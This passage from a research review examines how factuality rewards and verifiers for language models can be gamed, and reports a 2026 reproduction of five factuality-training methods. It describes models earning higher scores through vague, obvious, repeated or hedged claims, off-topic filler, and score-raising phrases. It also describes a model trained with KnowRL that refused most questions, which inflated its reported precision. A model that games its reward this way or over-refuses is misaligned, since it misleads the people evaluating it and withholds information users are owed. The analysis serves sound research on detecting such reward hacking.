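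FORK's score could also rank fixed samples, but every question would need a rubric. Using only the coverage part of the score would be risky. Ryu and colleagues describe an earlier method, RLCF, that built DPO pairs from checklist scores. The model began its answers with wordy preambles, so RLCF's developers had to add criteria against excessive and off-topic content.

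## Vague, obvious and hedged claims that pass fact-checking

A filter can require the chosen answer to match the rejected one in length, or to have at least as many supported claims. Neither rule measures how informative each claim is, so two answers with the same length and claim count can contain very different amounts of information.

### One sentence in five versions

The following example is invented, and its scores are inferred from how FActScore works, not measured. Every sentence has 11 or 12 words and makes three claims.

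| Version | Sentence | S | U | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific | Ma was born in Paris in 1951 and studied at Juilliard. | 2 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Vaguer | Ma was born in Europe in the 1950s and studied in America. | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Obvious | Ma is a person, has a name and has some abilities. | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
| Repeated | Ma was born in Paris, a Paris native whose birthplace was Paris. | 3 | 0 | 1.00 |
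| Hedged | Ma, perhaps born in Paris in 1951, possibly studied at Juilliard. | Depends on the verifier | | |

FActScore would split the specific sentence into three claims, that Ma was born in Paris, was born in 1951, and studied at Juilliard, a music school in New York. Ma's Wikipedia article supports the birthplace and the school but gives his birth year as 1955. It also supports all three claims in the vaguer sentence, and any article about Ma supports the obvious claims.

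FActScore extracts claims sentence by sentence and pools the results, so it would probably count three sentences about Paris as three supported claims. An extractor might merge the three mentions if they were in one sentence.

More selective verifiers would drop some of these claims. In one example from the instructions for *ElementCheck* (2026), "She is a famous actress" yields no claim because it has no details to check.

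In a pair ranked by factual precision, the vague, obvious or repeated sentence would rank above the specific one. The pair would pass Meta's length filter, which allows a 10% difference, and the chosen sentence would also have more supported claims than the rejected one. True but off-topic claims have a similar advantage, since Amatya and colleagues found that these claims received as much reward as relevant ones.

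### Removing obvious and repeated claims

A method called Core gives credit only for claims that are informative and distinct. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CORE*, insert it between the extraction of claims and the fact-check. It decides which of the N extracted claims to keep by solving

$$
\begin{aligned}
\text{maximise} \quad & \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i \\
\text{subject to} \quad & x_i \in \{0, 1\}, \qquad \sum_{i=1}^{N} p_i x_i \le 0, \\
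& x_i + x_j \le 1 \ \text{ if claim } i \text{ entails claim } j \text{ or the reverse}
\end{aligned}
$$

Here x_i is 1 if Core keeps claim i and 0 otherwise. One claim entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Born in Paris" entails "born in Europe", so the last constraint lets Core keep only one of them.

The constraint with p_i guards against faulty extraction. For each claim, p_i is p − 1 if the original sentence entails the claim and p if it does not, where p is a fixed number between 0 and 1. The sum of p_i over the kept claims is zero or less only if at least a share p of those claims are entailed by their original sentences.

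The weight w_i measures how surprising a claim is:

$$
w_i = \min_{h \in H} \, -\log P(\text{claim } i \mid h)
$$

H is a list of statements that are true of almost anyone in a biography, such as "Ma is a person", "Ma is famous" and "Ma has some abilities". A small model estimates the probabilities. Suppose it gives "born in Europe" a probability of 0.1 and "born in Paris" 0.01. The weights are then 2.3 and 4.6, so Core keeps "born in Paris" if an answer contains both. Claims that H already implies get a slightly negative weight, and Core drops them.

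Core uses the weights only to choose which claims to keep, and every kept claim counts equally towards precision. In the example, Core would remove all three obvious claims and keep one of the repeated ones. But it would keep all three vaguer claims, because none of them entails another. The vaguer sentence would still score 1.00, against 0.67 for the specific one.

#### Scores with and without Core

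Jiang and colleagues tested Core on deliberately bad biographies in two styles. One style consists of obvious statements, and the other repeats easy facts and lists alternatives for uncertain ones. They wrote a few examples in these styles, had Mistral 7B produce more, and then trained Mistral and GPT-2, a much smaller model from 2019, to write in each style. The table shows the precision of the resulting biographies.

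| Biographies | FActScore | FActScore with Core | SAFE | SAFE with Core |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral, ordinary | 54.0% | 49.6% | 61.7% | 61.3% |
| Mistral, obvious | 83.0% | 36.2% | 84.8% | 29.6% |
| Mistral, repetitive | 78.0% | 21.9% | 80.6% | 14.5% |
| GPT-2, obvious | 82.2% | 0.7% | 70.3% | 0.4% |
| GPT-2, repetitive | 35.4% | 5.4% | 36.0% | 4.4% |

Without Core, GPT-2's obvious statements scored far higher than Mistral's ordinary biographies, although GPT-2 stores much less factual knowledge. SAFE's relevance check did little to prevent this. With Core, all the bad biographies scored well below the ordinary ones.

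Removing duplicates doesn't fully explain the lower scores for repetition, since a single true claim still has a precision of 100%. Core also tends to keep the most surprising of several overlapping claims, and that claim is more likely to be false. In the paper's example, an answer stating that a coin landed both heads and tails scores 0% instead of 50%.

Core can also lower the score of normal text. Under SAFE, it lowered the score of Mistral's ordinary medical answers from 83.4% to 71.3%. This may be because the answers contained obvious or overlapping claims, or because Core removed useful ones.

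In another test, the researchers falsified about half of the true claims in ordinary biographies and then appended obvious or repetitive sentences. Adding fewer than ten of these sentences was enough for the altered biographies to score higher than the originals on FActScore. With Core, the altered biographies never scored higher than the originals.

These models imitated bad writing by design. The results show that a verifier can reward obvious and repetitive text, but not that DPO on precision-ranked pairs would lead a model to write it.

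### Vague claims that survive the filter

*Conformal Linguistic Calibration* provides more direct evidence that vague claims pass Core's filter. The researchers had several versions of Llama-3 8B make claims from biographies less specific, then checked only the claims that passed the filter. FActScore rose with every version. One trained version changed an exact date of birth to just the year and then, when it had to be more certain, to "a day that is not a typical or common birthdate".

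That last rewrite is nearly worthless, but the method that produced it has a sensible aim. It samples many answers to a question, groups those that mean the same thing, and writes a claim broad enough to cover several groups. If a model usually dates Brexit to 2020 but sometimes to 2019 or 2016, the method first widens the claim to include 2019, the nearest alternative. On two sets of short questions, broader claims were more often correct. The trained rewriter left the founding date of the United States unchanged at every confidence level shown.

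Simply asking Llama-3 to be less specific worked less well, because it often replaced a name with "someone" or "something". Both kinds of rewrite may pass a fact-check, but only a claim that covers the range of the model's own answers gives the reader roughly the information the model has.

### Phrases with no content

Some automatic checkers raise their scores for text that makes no factual claim at all. Ramprasad and Wallace (2024), in *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, tested six metrics that judge whether a summary agrees with its source document:

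| Metric | How it works |
|---|---|
| QuestEval | Asks questions about the two texts |
| SummaC-Conv | Tests whether the source entails the summary |
| UniEval, AlignScore, MiniCheck | Specialised models trained to score the match |
| ChatGPT-DA | Asks GPT-4o-mini for a rating |

To find phrases that might raise the scores, they looked for word pairs that were unusually common in high-scoring summaries, which gave them the fragment "the document discusses". They also wrote a sentence asserting that the summary agrees with the document, varying the wording slightly for each metric.

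On their own, these phrases scored over 0.2 points higher than real summaries on SummaC-Conv, UniEval, AlignScore and MiniCheck, whose scores run from 0 to 1. Appending them to a summary added 0.1 to 0.15 points, about as much as correcting its factual errors. The phrases had little effect on ChatGPT-DA's scores. In one hand-picked case, "the document discusses" raised MiniCheck's score for a claim about water having "structural memory" from 0.005 to 0.49.

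The researchers also tried filler about complex topics and a hedge-like sentence: "This summary reflects one possible understanding, though interpretations may differ." Neither adds information about the document.

#### What carries over to claim-by-claim verifiers

The same trick probably wouldn't work on FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore, which Ramprasad and Wallace did not test. These verifiers extract claims first, and "the document discusses" contains no claim. If FActScore turned the longer sentence into a claim, Wikipedia probably wouldn't support it, and precision would fall. The closest equivalent for these verifiers is an obvious claim, which they can extract and confirm.

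The weakness could still affect how a verifier judges each claim. Some pipelines use small trained models for that step, as FactTune did, and wording unrelated to the facts may affect their judgments.

A large model used as a judge appears more robust to filler, but GPT-4o-mini sometimes relied on its own knowledge instead of the source. When the researchers altered source documents to contradict well-known facts, it rated the unsupported summary above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, up from 0.2% with accurate sources.

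### Training models to prefer the more specific answer

Core changes the score, but training pairs can also reward specificity directly. In *InFact*, Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025) sorted the correct answers to 3,000 short questions into levels. If the question is where Barack Obama was born, the level 1 answer names the hospital, city, state and country. Level 2 leaves out the hospital, and level 3 gives only the United States. If a question has many answers, such as the awards someone has received, the full list is at level 1 and single items are at the lowest level.

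Training has two stages. In the first, the model answers each question and then learns from its result. If the answer was correct but could be more informative, it learns an answer from the next level up. If the answer was wrong, it learns to say that it doesn't know. The second stage scores answers as follows:

$$
R = \begin{cases} 1/\sqrt{j} & \text{if the answer is correct and at level } j \\ 0 & \text{if the model declines to answer} \\ -1 & \text{if the answer is wrong} \end{cases}
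$$

DPO then trains the model to prefer answers with higher scores. A correct but vague answer therefore ranks below a correct, specific one and above a refusal or an error.

Suppose a model assigns probability 1 to Obama having been born in the United States, an answer that scores 0.58, and probability q to its guess at the hospital. Naming the hospital has an expected score of q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1, which exceeds 0.58 when q is above 0.79, so the score encourages detail only when the model assigns it a fairly high probability.

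The table gives the results for Llama-3.1-8B on questions that test accuracy. Precision is the share of attempted questions answered correctly, and recall is the share of all questions answered correctly. The two are equal before training because the evaluation counts every question as attempted.

| Test | Precision before | Precision after | Recall before | Recall after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 53.5% | 70.1% | 53.5% | 47.2% |
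| PopQA | 38.5% | 65.5% | 38.5% | 35.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 34.9% | 59.4% | 34.9% | 26.2% |
| Natural Questions | 28.9% | 61.7% | 28.9% | 21.5% |
| PIQA | 80.2% | 86.9% | 80.2% | 75.1% |

Cohen and colleagues' model gave about a quarter fewer correct answers on TruthfulQA and Natural Questions, though they call the drops in recall minor. It attempted only about 35% of Natural Questions, so much of the gain in precision came from declining to answer. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025) warns that scores that count only attempted questions give models an incentive to decline.

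The evidence on informativeness is mixed. On QAMPARI, whose questions have many correct answers, recall nearly doubled from 8.9% to 17.4%, while precision stayed at about 22%. On GRANOLA QA, whose questions have answers at several levels of detail, the informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2, but accuracy rose by a similar proportion, from 61.1% to 74.8%. If the informativeness score gives wrong answers no credit, most of its rise could come from answering more questions correctly rather than giving more specific answers. Both datasets also supplied training questions.

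InFact has not been tested on long answers, where every claim would need its own set of more and less specific alternatives. Verifiers do not produce these. Length could also become a problem. Among 200 errors by the trained models, 13% were much longer answers, and Cohen and colleagues suspect the models learned to associate length with informativeness.

### How verifiers treat a hedge

The effect of a hedge such as "may have been born in Paris" depends on both the verifier and whether the claim is true.

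| Treatment | Precision after hedging a false claim | Precision after hedging a true claim |
|---|---|---|
| Remove "may" and check the rest | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| Leave the claim out | Rises | Falls, unless all claims are true |
| Check only whether it is possible | Rises | Unchanged |

If the verifier checks only whether a claim is possible, the model can improve its score by hedging everything. If the verifier excludes hedged claims from the score, hedging a claim improves the score whenever omitting it would, so a very accurate model could learn to hedge even claims it usually gets right.

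No published test appears to show how FActScore, SAFE or VeriScore treats hedged sentences. Song and colleagues exclude content such as advice and opinion from VeriScore, but these exclusions do not clearly cover a hedged statement about someone's birthplace. *Conformal Linguistic Calibration* notes that fact-checking pipelines often overlook hedging.

*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) offers a stricter standard by requiring the source text to entail each extracted claim. "May have been born in Paris" does not entail "was born in Paris", so an extractor that drops the hedge makes an error. The paper's own extractor, Claimify, met the standard for 99% of its claims, though this figure is not limited to hedged claims. *MIST* (2022), an earlier study of modal verbs in scientific English, proposes keeping the hedge as a label, so that "X might influence Y"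 becomes the claim that X influences Y, marked as speculation.

### Whether a hedge is honest

An honest hedge can be more useful than an omission because it gives the reader a possible fact and a warning to check it. This works only if the model hedges more when it is more likely to be wrong.

There is some evidence that models hedge more often when they are wrong. In *Don't Pick a Winner* (2026), answers from a Qwen model were correct 79.9% of the time when it expressed confidence, 41.7% when it used words such as "likely", and 28.3% when it was "not sure". But 67% of its answers contained no such words. *Wrong with Confidence* (2026) found a weaker pattern, with 64.0% of hedged answers and 40.2% of unhedged ones wrong. Three quarters of all wrong answers had no hedge. Readers may also disagree about what a hedge means. According to *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*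 (2025), "I believe" could reasonably indicate 30% or 70% confidence.

The case against hedging is that it can help a model avoid the check. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), which trains a model to describe images, treats both repetition and unnecessary hedging as ways to exploit the reward. Its judge counts a hedge as an error if the image supports a definite statement. A further penalty multiplies the reward by

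$$
\exp\left(-c \cdot \max(0,\, n_{\text{amb}} - n_{\text{free}})\right)
$$

where n_amb is the number of phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B", and n_free is an allowance that depends on the length of the caption. If c were 0.1, a caption with five phrases above its allowance would lose 39% of its reward.

This standard suits captions because the model has the picture as input. A model that writes from memory has no access to the verifier's evidence. If Wikipedia clearly states a birthplace that the model is uncertain about, the standard would penalize a hedge that accurately reflects that uncertainty.

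#### Pairs that teach a model to express uncertainty

In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) trained models to hedge only where needed. They checked each long answer with FActScore and had GPT-4o rewrite it in two ways. The better version keeps the true claims and replaces false ones with statements such as "I am not sure when Ma was born". The worse version keeps the false claims and expresses uncertainty about true ones. The original answer ranks between them. They trained the model on the better versions with SFT, then on all the pairs with DPO.

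Their accuracy score leaves uncertain statements out, so it is S/(S + U). The results for Mistral 7B were:

| | Biographies | LongFact | WildHallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| S before and after | 17.7 → 12.3 | 28.4 → 21.8 | 20.8 → 18.9 |
| U before and after | 27.9 → 6.5 | 4.6 → 2.1 | 8.3 → 3.5 |
| Uncertain statements after | 6.3 | 5.4 | 4.5 |
| Accuracy before and after | 38.8% → 65.4% | 86.2% → 91.3% | 71.5% → 84.4% |
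| Length in tokens | 401 → 256 | 283 → 278 | 212 → 267 |

The LongFact results contradict Yang and colleagues' conclusion that the method preserves the total information. Answers stayed almost the same length, but the model made 6.6 fewer true claims and only 2.5 fewer false ones per answer, so S − U fell from 23.9 to 19.7. On biographies, false claims made up about 80% of the net reduction in definite claims, so the caution was worthwhile there.

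The researchers also tested whether the model's doubts were justified. They excluded statements that were too general, turned each remaining uncertain statement into a short question, and counted the doubt as justified if the model answered wrongly. The doubt was justified for 80.7% of the uncertain statements in biographies, but for only 54.6% of those on LongFact, which covered the subjects the model knew best.

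Annotators rated the answers most helpful when the target share of uncertain statements in the training data was 20%. At 60%, helpfulness and fluency fell. Annotators valued being told that the model did not know an important detail, such as a date of birth.

#### Scoring the claim and the confidence separately

Another approach is to state confidence outside the claim. In *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), the model lists its claims with a confidence value for each. It first learns to give accurate confidence values, then trains with a reward of 1 − ε for each correct claim and −ε for each incorrect one. An extra claim raises the expected reward if its chance of being correct is above ε. The whole answer gets −1 if its relevance, verifiability or faithfulness is too low.

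Expressing low confidence in a claim does not change whether it is correct, so the model cannot make a false claim count as correct by hedging. It could still gain by making a claim vaguer, as long as the claim remains verifiable.

No study appears to have measured vagueness or hedging in precision-ranked pairs themselves. Researchers could do this without training a model, by counting the hedging words in the chosen and rejected answers and comparing the average Core weight of their claims. If the chosen answers had more hedges or lower weights than rejected answers of the same length, the ranking would be favouring less informative claims before DPO began.

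## The 2026 reproduction of five factuality methods

Most of the results so far come from each method's own developers, who used different models, test questions and verifiers. Amatya and colleagues reran five methods in roughly their original set-ups, then trained all five on one model and scored the answers the same way. None of the published results reproduced in full. On the common test, apart from a result that depended on extremely short answers, only one improvement over the untrained model was statistically significant, and it was small.

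Three of the methods are FLAME, FactAlign and the online reward that Chen and colleagues developed at Meta. The other two, KnowRL and FAITH, come from work on short factual questions.

### KnowRL and FAITH

*KnowRL* (Ren, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) uses online reinforcement learning to reduce hallucinations in reasoning models. A correct answer earns 2 points, a refusal 1 and a wrong answer −1. The model also gains or loses a point for its format. A wrong answer can earn partial credit if FActScore finds support for the facts in the reasoning.

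Dong, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *FAITH*, tell the model how well it seems to know the answer to each question:

1. The model answers each training question six times.
2. Software assigns the question one of four states, depending on whether any answer was correct and whether all six meant the same thing.
3. The model trains with SFT on the correct short answers, with a description of the state in the prompt.
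4. Reinforcement learning adds a reward of 1 for a correct answer, plus a number from −2 to 2 that depends on the state.
5. A second model uses Wikipedia passages to correct the final answers.

The number in step 4 is the same for every answer to a given question, so only the point for correctness distinguishes a better answer from a worse one.

### The common test

Amatya and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct as the starting model for the common test, as Chen and colleagues had in their work. They left the model's original weights unchanged and trained adapters, which are small sets of additional weights. Training adapters takes much less compute than full training.

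The test used 495 biography prompts and 253 general fact-seeking prompts from Alpaca Fact. VeriScore extracted and checked the claims, and a language model labelled whether each claim was relevant to the prompt. The researchers fixed K at 20 for biographies and 19 for the general prompts. They compared each trained model with the untrained one on the same prompts, and corrected the significance tests for the number of comparisons.

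In the table, "relevant S" is the number of supported claims that are also relevant, and F1@K counts only these claims.

| Test | Training | T | S | Relevant S | Precision | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | None | 27.6 | 12.0 | 10.6 | 35.1% | 0.325 |
| | FLAME | 23.5 | 10.6 | 9.7 | 33.8% | 0.324 |
| | FactAlign | 27.1 | 11.7 | 10.4 | 34.3% | 0.326 |
| | KnowRL | 29.8 | 11.3 | 10.0 | 28.1% | 0.291 |
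| | Meta's reward | 25.4 | 10.1 | 9.0 | 34.2% | 0.342 |
| | FAITH | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 37.4% | 0.036 |
| General | None | 29.4 | 19.9 | 15.9 | 61.8% | 0.500 |
| | FLAME | 26.6 | 18.2 | 14.5 | 62.1% | 0.492 |
| | FactAlign | 28.1 | 18.1 | 14.4 | 59.8% | 0.478 |
| | KnowRL | 33.1 | 20.8 | 16.9 | 58.2% | 0.500 |
| | Meta's reward | 25.4 | 17.6 | 13.2 | 62.4% | 0.489 |
| | FAITH | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 10.1% | 0.012 |

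FLAME's biographies lost about four claims each, roughly 1.4 true and 2.7 false. Recall fell from 47.2% to 43.6%, a statistically significant drop, but the small change in precision was not significant.

The precision figures are averages over answers, and an answer with no claims counts as zero. Dividing FLAME's average S by its average T gives 45%, compared with 43% for the untrained model, so by that measure FLAME cut false claims slightly more than true ones.

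The one small improvement came from Meta's reward, which raised F1@K on biographies from 0.325 to 0.342 even though the model made fewer true claims. The score may have risen because the model left fewer answers empty. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, it declined to answer 41% of the time, compared with 81% for the untrained model. If it also attempted more biographies, it would have replaced some scores of zero with low positive ones.

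#### Where the claims were lost

FLAME and Meta's method both begin with SFT. Amatya and colleagues also tested the models after this step, before any training on pairs or rewards.

| Test | Method | S, untrained | S after SFT | S at the end | Precision after SFT | Precision at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | FLAME | 12.0 | 10.3 | 10.6 | 33.4% | 33.8% |
| | Meta's reward | 12.0 | 10.3 | 10.1 | 35.3% | 34.2% |
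| General | FLAME | 19.9 | 17.3 | 18.2 | 59.4% | 62.1% |
| | Meta's reward | 19.9 | 17.1 | 17.6 | 61.6% | 62.4% |

FLAME's count of true claims fell before the model was trained on any preference pairs. DPO then added a few true claims, though the increase is small enough to be noise. FLAME's shorter biographies are therefore not evidence that training on precision-ranked pairs makes a model write less.

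The SFT examples are a more likely cause. Amatya and colleagues reused examples written by people and by Llama-2 70B from their rerun of the original FLAME. The 8B model already wrote long answers, and SFT on these examples shortened its biographies from 13.6 to 11.6 sentences.

For Meta's reward, the early drop in supported claims matches the original experiment, in which SFT also reduced the number of true claims. Online training in the original then raised that number above its level before SFT. In the reproduction, online training lasted 400 steps, about 11% as many as in the original, and the number of supported claims did not recover.

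### What counts as precision when an answer has no claims

FAITH had the highest biography precision in the common test, but it averaged 0.6 claims per answer. Its biographies averaged 3 words, compared with 274 for the untrained model. SFT on short answers caused this shortening, and reinforcement learning did not reverse it.

The long-form test may be unfair to FAITH. Amatya and colleagues include FAITH because its developers, Dong and colleagues, present it as a general method for improving factuality. But Dong and colleagues define their task as giving short answers, and all their tests use short questions, so the long-form result is weak evidence of how well FAITH performs that task.

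FAITH's precision depends heavily on how answers without claims are scored. On the general prompts, it is 10.1% if those answers count as zero and 78.1% if the average leaves them out. The ratio of these figures implies that only about 13% of the answers contained any claims. Leaving out the rest would make FAITH look more precise than any other model in the table, even though FAITH provides almost no information.

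Counting an empty answer as zero gives an honest "I don't know" the same score as an answer in which every claim is false. Leaving empty answers out of the average lets a model raise its score by answering only easy questions. Reporting the share of empty answers and the number of supported claims avoids having to choose between these rules. *Copying Is Not Grounding*, another 2026 study, similarly reports a count of supported sentences, which falls when a model writes less.

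#### The effect of K

F1@K reveals that FAITH's answers are short, but the choice of K changes all the scores. The next table shows scores for one set of answers at three values of K, each the median number of claims in a different group of models. The answers come from an earlier round of scoring, so the figures differ slightly from those above. The figures also include irrelevant claims.

| Test | K | Untrained | FLAME | Meta's reward | FAITH |
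|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 5 | 0.442 | 0.435 | 0.464 | 0.164 |
| | 20 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.399 | 0.049 |
| | 29 | 0.331 | 0.326 | 0.347 | 0.034 |
| General | 7 | 0.684 | 0.681 | 0.704 | 0.048 |
| | 18 | 0.615 | 0.609 | 0.641 | 0.022 |
| | 24 | 0.574 | 0.568 | 0.600 | 0.017 |

The lowest values of K come from a group that included five versions of FAITH, whose very short answers lowered the median and so raised the other models' scores.

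The four models stay in the same order at all three settings, but small differences are less reliable. The significant gain for Meta's reward on biographies disappears when K rises from 20 to 23, the median after the researchers added that model to the group.

### KnowRL's refusals

Short questions give an even simpler example of precision rising as information is lost. Ren and colleagues exclude refusals from accuracy, so their score is the share of attempted questions that the model answered correctly. Amatya and colleagues tested the released KnowRL model on 500 SimpleQA questions. The number of answered questions below is calculated from the published refusal rates.

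| | Refused | Answered | Correct | Share of answers that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before KnowRL | 51 | 449 | 9 | 2.0% |
| After KnowRL | 465 | 35 | 2 | 5.7% |

The published improvement, from 1.9% to 4.6%, appears to reproduce, but the trained model answered only 2 questions correctly, down from 9. With so few answers, one fewer correct answer would have reduced the score to 2.9%.

The reward helps explain the refusals. Suppose the model has a probability p of answering correctly. Ignoring the format points and any credit for the reasoning, an attempt has an expected reward of

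$$
2p - (1-p) = 3p - 1
$$

A refusal always scores 1, so attempting an answer gives a higher expected score only if p, the probability of being correct, is above 2/3. A model that gets about 2% of its answers right would usually score higher by refusing.

This may be the right behaviour when a wrong answer would do serious harm. The new model also gave far fewer wrong answers, 33 instead of 440. The problem is reporting the result as higher accuracy without also giving the refusal rate and the number of correct answers.

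The reward did not always lead to refusals, however, because the outcome also depended on the training settings. In four of Amatya and colleagues' own training runs, the model refused almost every question by the end. A fifth run, which began with SFT and used the learning rate from the paper, kept refusals near 0.2%. Starting with SFT did not prevent this collapse into refusals at the higher learning rate in the released software.

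FLAME had a milder version of the same effect in the common test. On 1,000 SimpleQA questions, the model attempted 149 instead of 188. Its correct answers fell from 34 to 32, while its accuracy on attempted questions rose from 18.1% to 21.5%.

### The original set-ups

The common test used a model that most of the original papers did not use, so a method could fail there and still work as published. The reruns in the original set-ups are better evidence of which results hold.

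#### FLAME

Amatya and colleagues retrained Llama-2 70B in four ways. The factuality figures are FActScore precision, and the win rate is against a model trained with ordinary SFT and then on helpfulness pairs.

| Training | Biographies | Alpaca Fact | FAVA | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SFT | 53.9% | 44.3% | 54.7% | 26.1% |
| Ordinary SFT and helpfulness pairs | 51.6% | 43.7% | 51.5% | 50.0% |
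| Factuality-aware SFT | 54.6% | 45.5% | 54.2% | 19.3% |
| Full FLAME | 54.2% | 46.2% | 50.9% | 37.7% |

In the reproduction, FLAME was again more factual than the helpfulness-trained model on biographies and Alpaca Fact, by about 2.5 points on each. The original advantage on biographies was 5.6 points. FLAME had no advantage on FAVA.

The result for helpfulness did not reproduce. Lin and colleagues had found the two models about equally helpful, but here the judge preferred FLAME only 37.7% of the time. Correcting for answer length raised this to only 38.6%, so the judge's general preference for longer answers explains little of the gap. The researchers' substitutions may explain more. The original reward models were unavailable, so they used the SFT model to judge helpfulness and a different checker for factuality. They also had to use a newer GPT-4 model to calculate win rates.

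#### FactAlign

The released FactAlign model held up better. Amatya and colleagues compared it with Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 190 LongFact prompts.

| | T | S | U | Precision | F1@100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 46.0 | 30.5 | 14.7 | 67.5% | 41.5 |
| FactAlign | 45.2 | 32.4 | 12.0 | 73.0% | 44.1 |

The number of true claims rose by 6% while the total barely changed, so this improvement cannot come from making fewer claims. F1@100 rose by 2.7 points (confidence interval 1.3 to 4.2), which was less than in the original paper, where the model made many more claims both before and after training.

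The researchers also retrained Gemma 2B without the general preference data that FactAlign normally mixes in. F1@100 fell by 2.6 points, in line with the original finding that the method needs this data. The average answer shrank from 705 to 593 words, but claims per 100 words rose from 7.7 to 10.0. These figures suggest that claims per answer rose from about 54 to 59, whereas word count alone would have suggested a decrease. False claims grew faster than true ones.

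#### Meta's reward and FAITH

In a short first run with Meta's reward, precision rose by 1.1 points on biographies and 2.8 on Alpaca Fact, only about one tenth as much as in the original experiment. Supported claims fell from 12.1 to 10.9 on biographies and from 20.0 to 18.1 on Alpaca Fact. This run left out the judge term, so Amatya and colleagues repeated it with the full reward and used the resulting model in the common test. The two models' long-form scores differed by less than two points.

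Neither run shows what the full training would have done. The average reward rose by only 0.014 during the first run, so the model had learned little. The effect of longer training can also differ between models. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the precision term in Meta's reward with an all-or-nothing score, and claims per answer rose from 16.0 to 19.9 for a Qwen model but fell from 19.4 to 8.9 for a DeepSeek model.

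For FAITH, the researchers ran reinforcement learning on about 11% of the training prompts, using each one twice, and omitted the Wikipedia correction step. Precision on questions the model was expected to know rose by 0.3 points, compared with the 1.2 points Dong and colleagues had reported for the same stage. The retrained model almost never refused, even though FAITH had classified between 17% and 56% of the questions in each test as unknown.

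### Filler claims

Amatya and colleagues use the term *filler claim* for a claim that is true but doesn't address the prompt. One of their models responded that it had no information about Diego Suarez, a garden designer, then wrote that garden designers consider climate and soil, and named several well-known ones. When asked about the artist Kubota Beisen, it wrote about Hokusai and other Japanese artists instead.

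The answer about Suarez scored 0.93 for factuality. These examples come from the run without the judge term. That term adds at most 0.1 to the reward, so including it could not have changed much. In the run with the full reward, the judge preferred about a third of the model's answers to the original model's, which added 0.03 to an average reward of around 0.3.

Each model that wrote at length included filler in 36% to 46% of its biographies. Removing irrelevant claims lowered these models' precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 on the general prompts.

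Training does not seem to have caused most of this filler. The difference between S and relevant S in the first table gives the number of filler claims per answer. After training with Meta's reward, it fell from 1.4 to 1.1 in biographies and rose from 4.0 to 4.4 on the general prompts. The reward does allow filler, though, and the fall in win rates that Chen and colleagues observed suggests that full training may add more of it than this short run did.

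Repetition can also raise S. VeriScore extracted three claims about Jessie Mae Brown Beavers from one FactAlign biography: that she was a community leader, "an community leader" and an activist. It counted all three as supported. In another answer, it counted bare song titles as supported claims.

### How reliable the labels are

To check the automatic labels, two of the researchers independently reviewed 300 claims, 50 from each of the six models. They did not see the labels and judged support only from the evidence provided. They agreed with each other on support for 78% of the claims and on relevance for 84%. Both marked 24 of the 300 as not being claims.

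The next table covers the claims on which the two reviewers agreed.

| Automatic label | Share the reviewers confirmed |
|---|---|
| Supported | 97% |
| Unsupported | 65% |
| Relevant | 99% |
| Irrelevant | 55% |

VeriScore mostly erred by rejecting claims that the evidence supported, so the real precision is probably higher than reported. The relevance check was also too strict, so the filler counts above are probably too high. Because the reviewers looked at equal numbers of claims with each combination of labels, these percentages cannot be used to correct the model averages directly.

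The source of evidence mattered more than the choice of method. When the researchers checked the biographies against each person's Wikipedia article instead of web search results, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length. FLAME and Meta's reward moved from slightly below the untrained model to above it, and the difference for Meta's reward was significant.

Claim extraction adds more noise. Two runs on the same answers produced identical lists of claims for fewer than half of them. In a separate test with FactAlign's verifier, scoring the same model twice on 64 prompts gave F1@100 values 1.5 points apart. Differences of one or two points between single runs are therefore weak evidence of a real difference.

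### What the reproduction can settle

Each method had only one training run in the common test, so the significance tests account for variation between prompts but not between training runs. Adapters, substitute parts and smaller budgets could also have weakened the methods. A result close to the untrained model's therefore shows that this version of the method had little effect, but doesn't show that the original did not work.

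The evidence against some published interpretations is stronger. KnowRL's released model comes from its own developers, so a small training budget cannot explain its refusals. The released FactAlign model is similarly direct evidence in the other direction, because it made more true claims without making more claims overall.

Amatya and colleagues contacted the developers of all five methods. By the time the paper appeared in October 2026, only FAITH's developers had replied. They supplied the missing data for the Wikipedia correction step and confirmed that they had lost its settings for Llama-3. The other four groups may still be able to explain some of the discrepancies.
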